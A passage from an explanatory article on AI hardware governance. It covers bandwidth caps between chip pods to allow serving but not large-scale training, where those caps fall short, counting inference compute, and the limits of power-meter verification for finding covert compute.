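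Some large runs may also repeat their training steps too slowly for the detector, which covers rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. By one estimate, each training step of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, which is 0.16 cycles per second. Inspectors could extend the search to slower rhythms, but they would need longer stretches of data.

### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

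Inspectors could also arrange the hardware so that it can serve models but not train large ones. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the think tank RAND described an early version of this idea in a January 2024 report. According to RAND's summary, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the report looked for technical features that could exempt chips from export controls, and one proposal was to manufacture chips in a "fixed set", with fast links only to one another. In 2025, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* also recommended fixed sets and bandwidth limits to prevent unauthorised training.

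*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea to chips already in use. Operators would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the cables and switches in person and with cameras, and shield the pods against hidden radio links. They wouldn't need to see code, data or weights.

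The example uses Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. If each pod trains a copy of the model, it has to send and receive 810 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. At 6.2 seconds per step, that takes 131 GB/s in each direction. A pod that serves the model can read about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. Each token is one of 128,000 vocabulary entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify it, and the pod receives

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second.

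Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 125 KB/s, or one megabit per second. They also consider low-communication training that exchanges a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often.

| What crosses the cap | Data | Time available | Time at 125 KB/s | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary training | 810 GB | 6.2 s | 75 days | About 1 million times |
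| Updates, low-communication training | 8.1 GB | 620 s | 18 hours | About 105 times |
| One second of prompts | 85 KB | 1 s | 0.68 s | None |

Even with the low-communication method, a three-month training run would take about 26 years. A user with a 1,000-token prompt would wait an extra 17 milliseconds.

Loading a new model through the cap would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that briefly allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody used those periods for training.

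### Would the cap still work?

Low-communication training is the most obvious threat to the cap. Scher and Thiergart assume a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. Covenant-72B achieved about 2,200-fold in practice. But if later methods needed a tenth of the bandwidth they assume, the slowdown would shrink from 105-fold to about tenfold. Scher and Thiergart doubt that training will ever need as little bandwidth as serving, but expect regulators would have to adjust the cap over time.

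Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict with the cap, because much of the work is generating answers, which looks like serving. The cap would still interfere with it, since the generating chips need new weights after each update. Sending Llama 3.1 405B's weights in 8-bit form would take 37 days under the cap. Producing synthetic data with a fixed model needs no such updates, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the cap would not stop it. If this kind of generation came to make up most of the computation in training, the cap would be much less useful.

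Changes in serving since 2024 also narrow the margin. In the SemiAnalysis tests with coding agents, a GB200 system handled about 65,000 tokens per second per GPU, most of them apparently cached prompt tokens. For 128 such GPUs, the incoming text would be about 18 MB/s, which is 140 times the cap and more than the 13 MB/s that low-communication training needs in the example. If the pod kept earlier text and received only the new 4%, it would still need six times the cap. Better text compression would lower the bandwidth that serving needs, and training on faster chips would need more, but regulators could not simply adopt the 2024 figure.

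Modern serving systems also move KV caches. A 43 GB cache would take four days to transfer under the cap, so each pod would need its own prefill machines, decode machines and cache storage.

Pod size is another difficulty, because the cap does not prevent training within a pod. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A TPU 8i pod, with eight times as many chips, could reach it in less than four months on the earlier assumptions. The large, tightly connected groups of chips that make inference fast are also increasingly able to train a model on their own, so regulators might have to accept less efficient serving to limit training meaningfully.

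Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms governments should start developing early. NVIDIA's LPU is nearly one, though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

### Counting inference compute

Even a perfect method of separating training from serving might not be enough. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve their systems by using more computation to run them instead of to pre-train them. Ord distinguishes inference for users from inference inside a developer's training programme, and argues that rapid growth in the first kind would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. A model could stay below the threshold during training and become much more capable when given more computation per answer.

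Regulators could respond by counting inference compute as well, but they would first have to decide what to add up. A training token takes three times as many operations as an inference token, so a model's total inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Covenant-72B, that would be 3.3 trillion tokens. A limit on this total would mainly apply to popular models, since a million short answers can take as much computation as one very long attempt at a difficult problem.

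Counting the computation spent on each task would better reflect Ord's concern, but it would require records of individual requests, which raises privacy problems. For inference during development, regulators could add the computation used to generate answers and synthetic data to the training total. They would then need to trace which model's output was used to train which other model, possibly across several data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference compute.

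Regulators would also need to measure how much computation took place, which is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter puts only a loose limit on this, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. From measurements of A100s, they calculated that in the worst case, unnoticed hidden work could reach 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. In one schedule designed to match the expected energy use, at least 41% stayed hidden.

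Inspectors can do better if the operator keeps a register of all jobs and lets them rerun some of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, so that neither learns the other's secrets. If inspectors can rerun work and the strictest other conditions also apply, Kimpson and colleagues' limit falls to 5.9% of peak capacity, assuming the declared work really took place. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that would still be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months.
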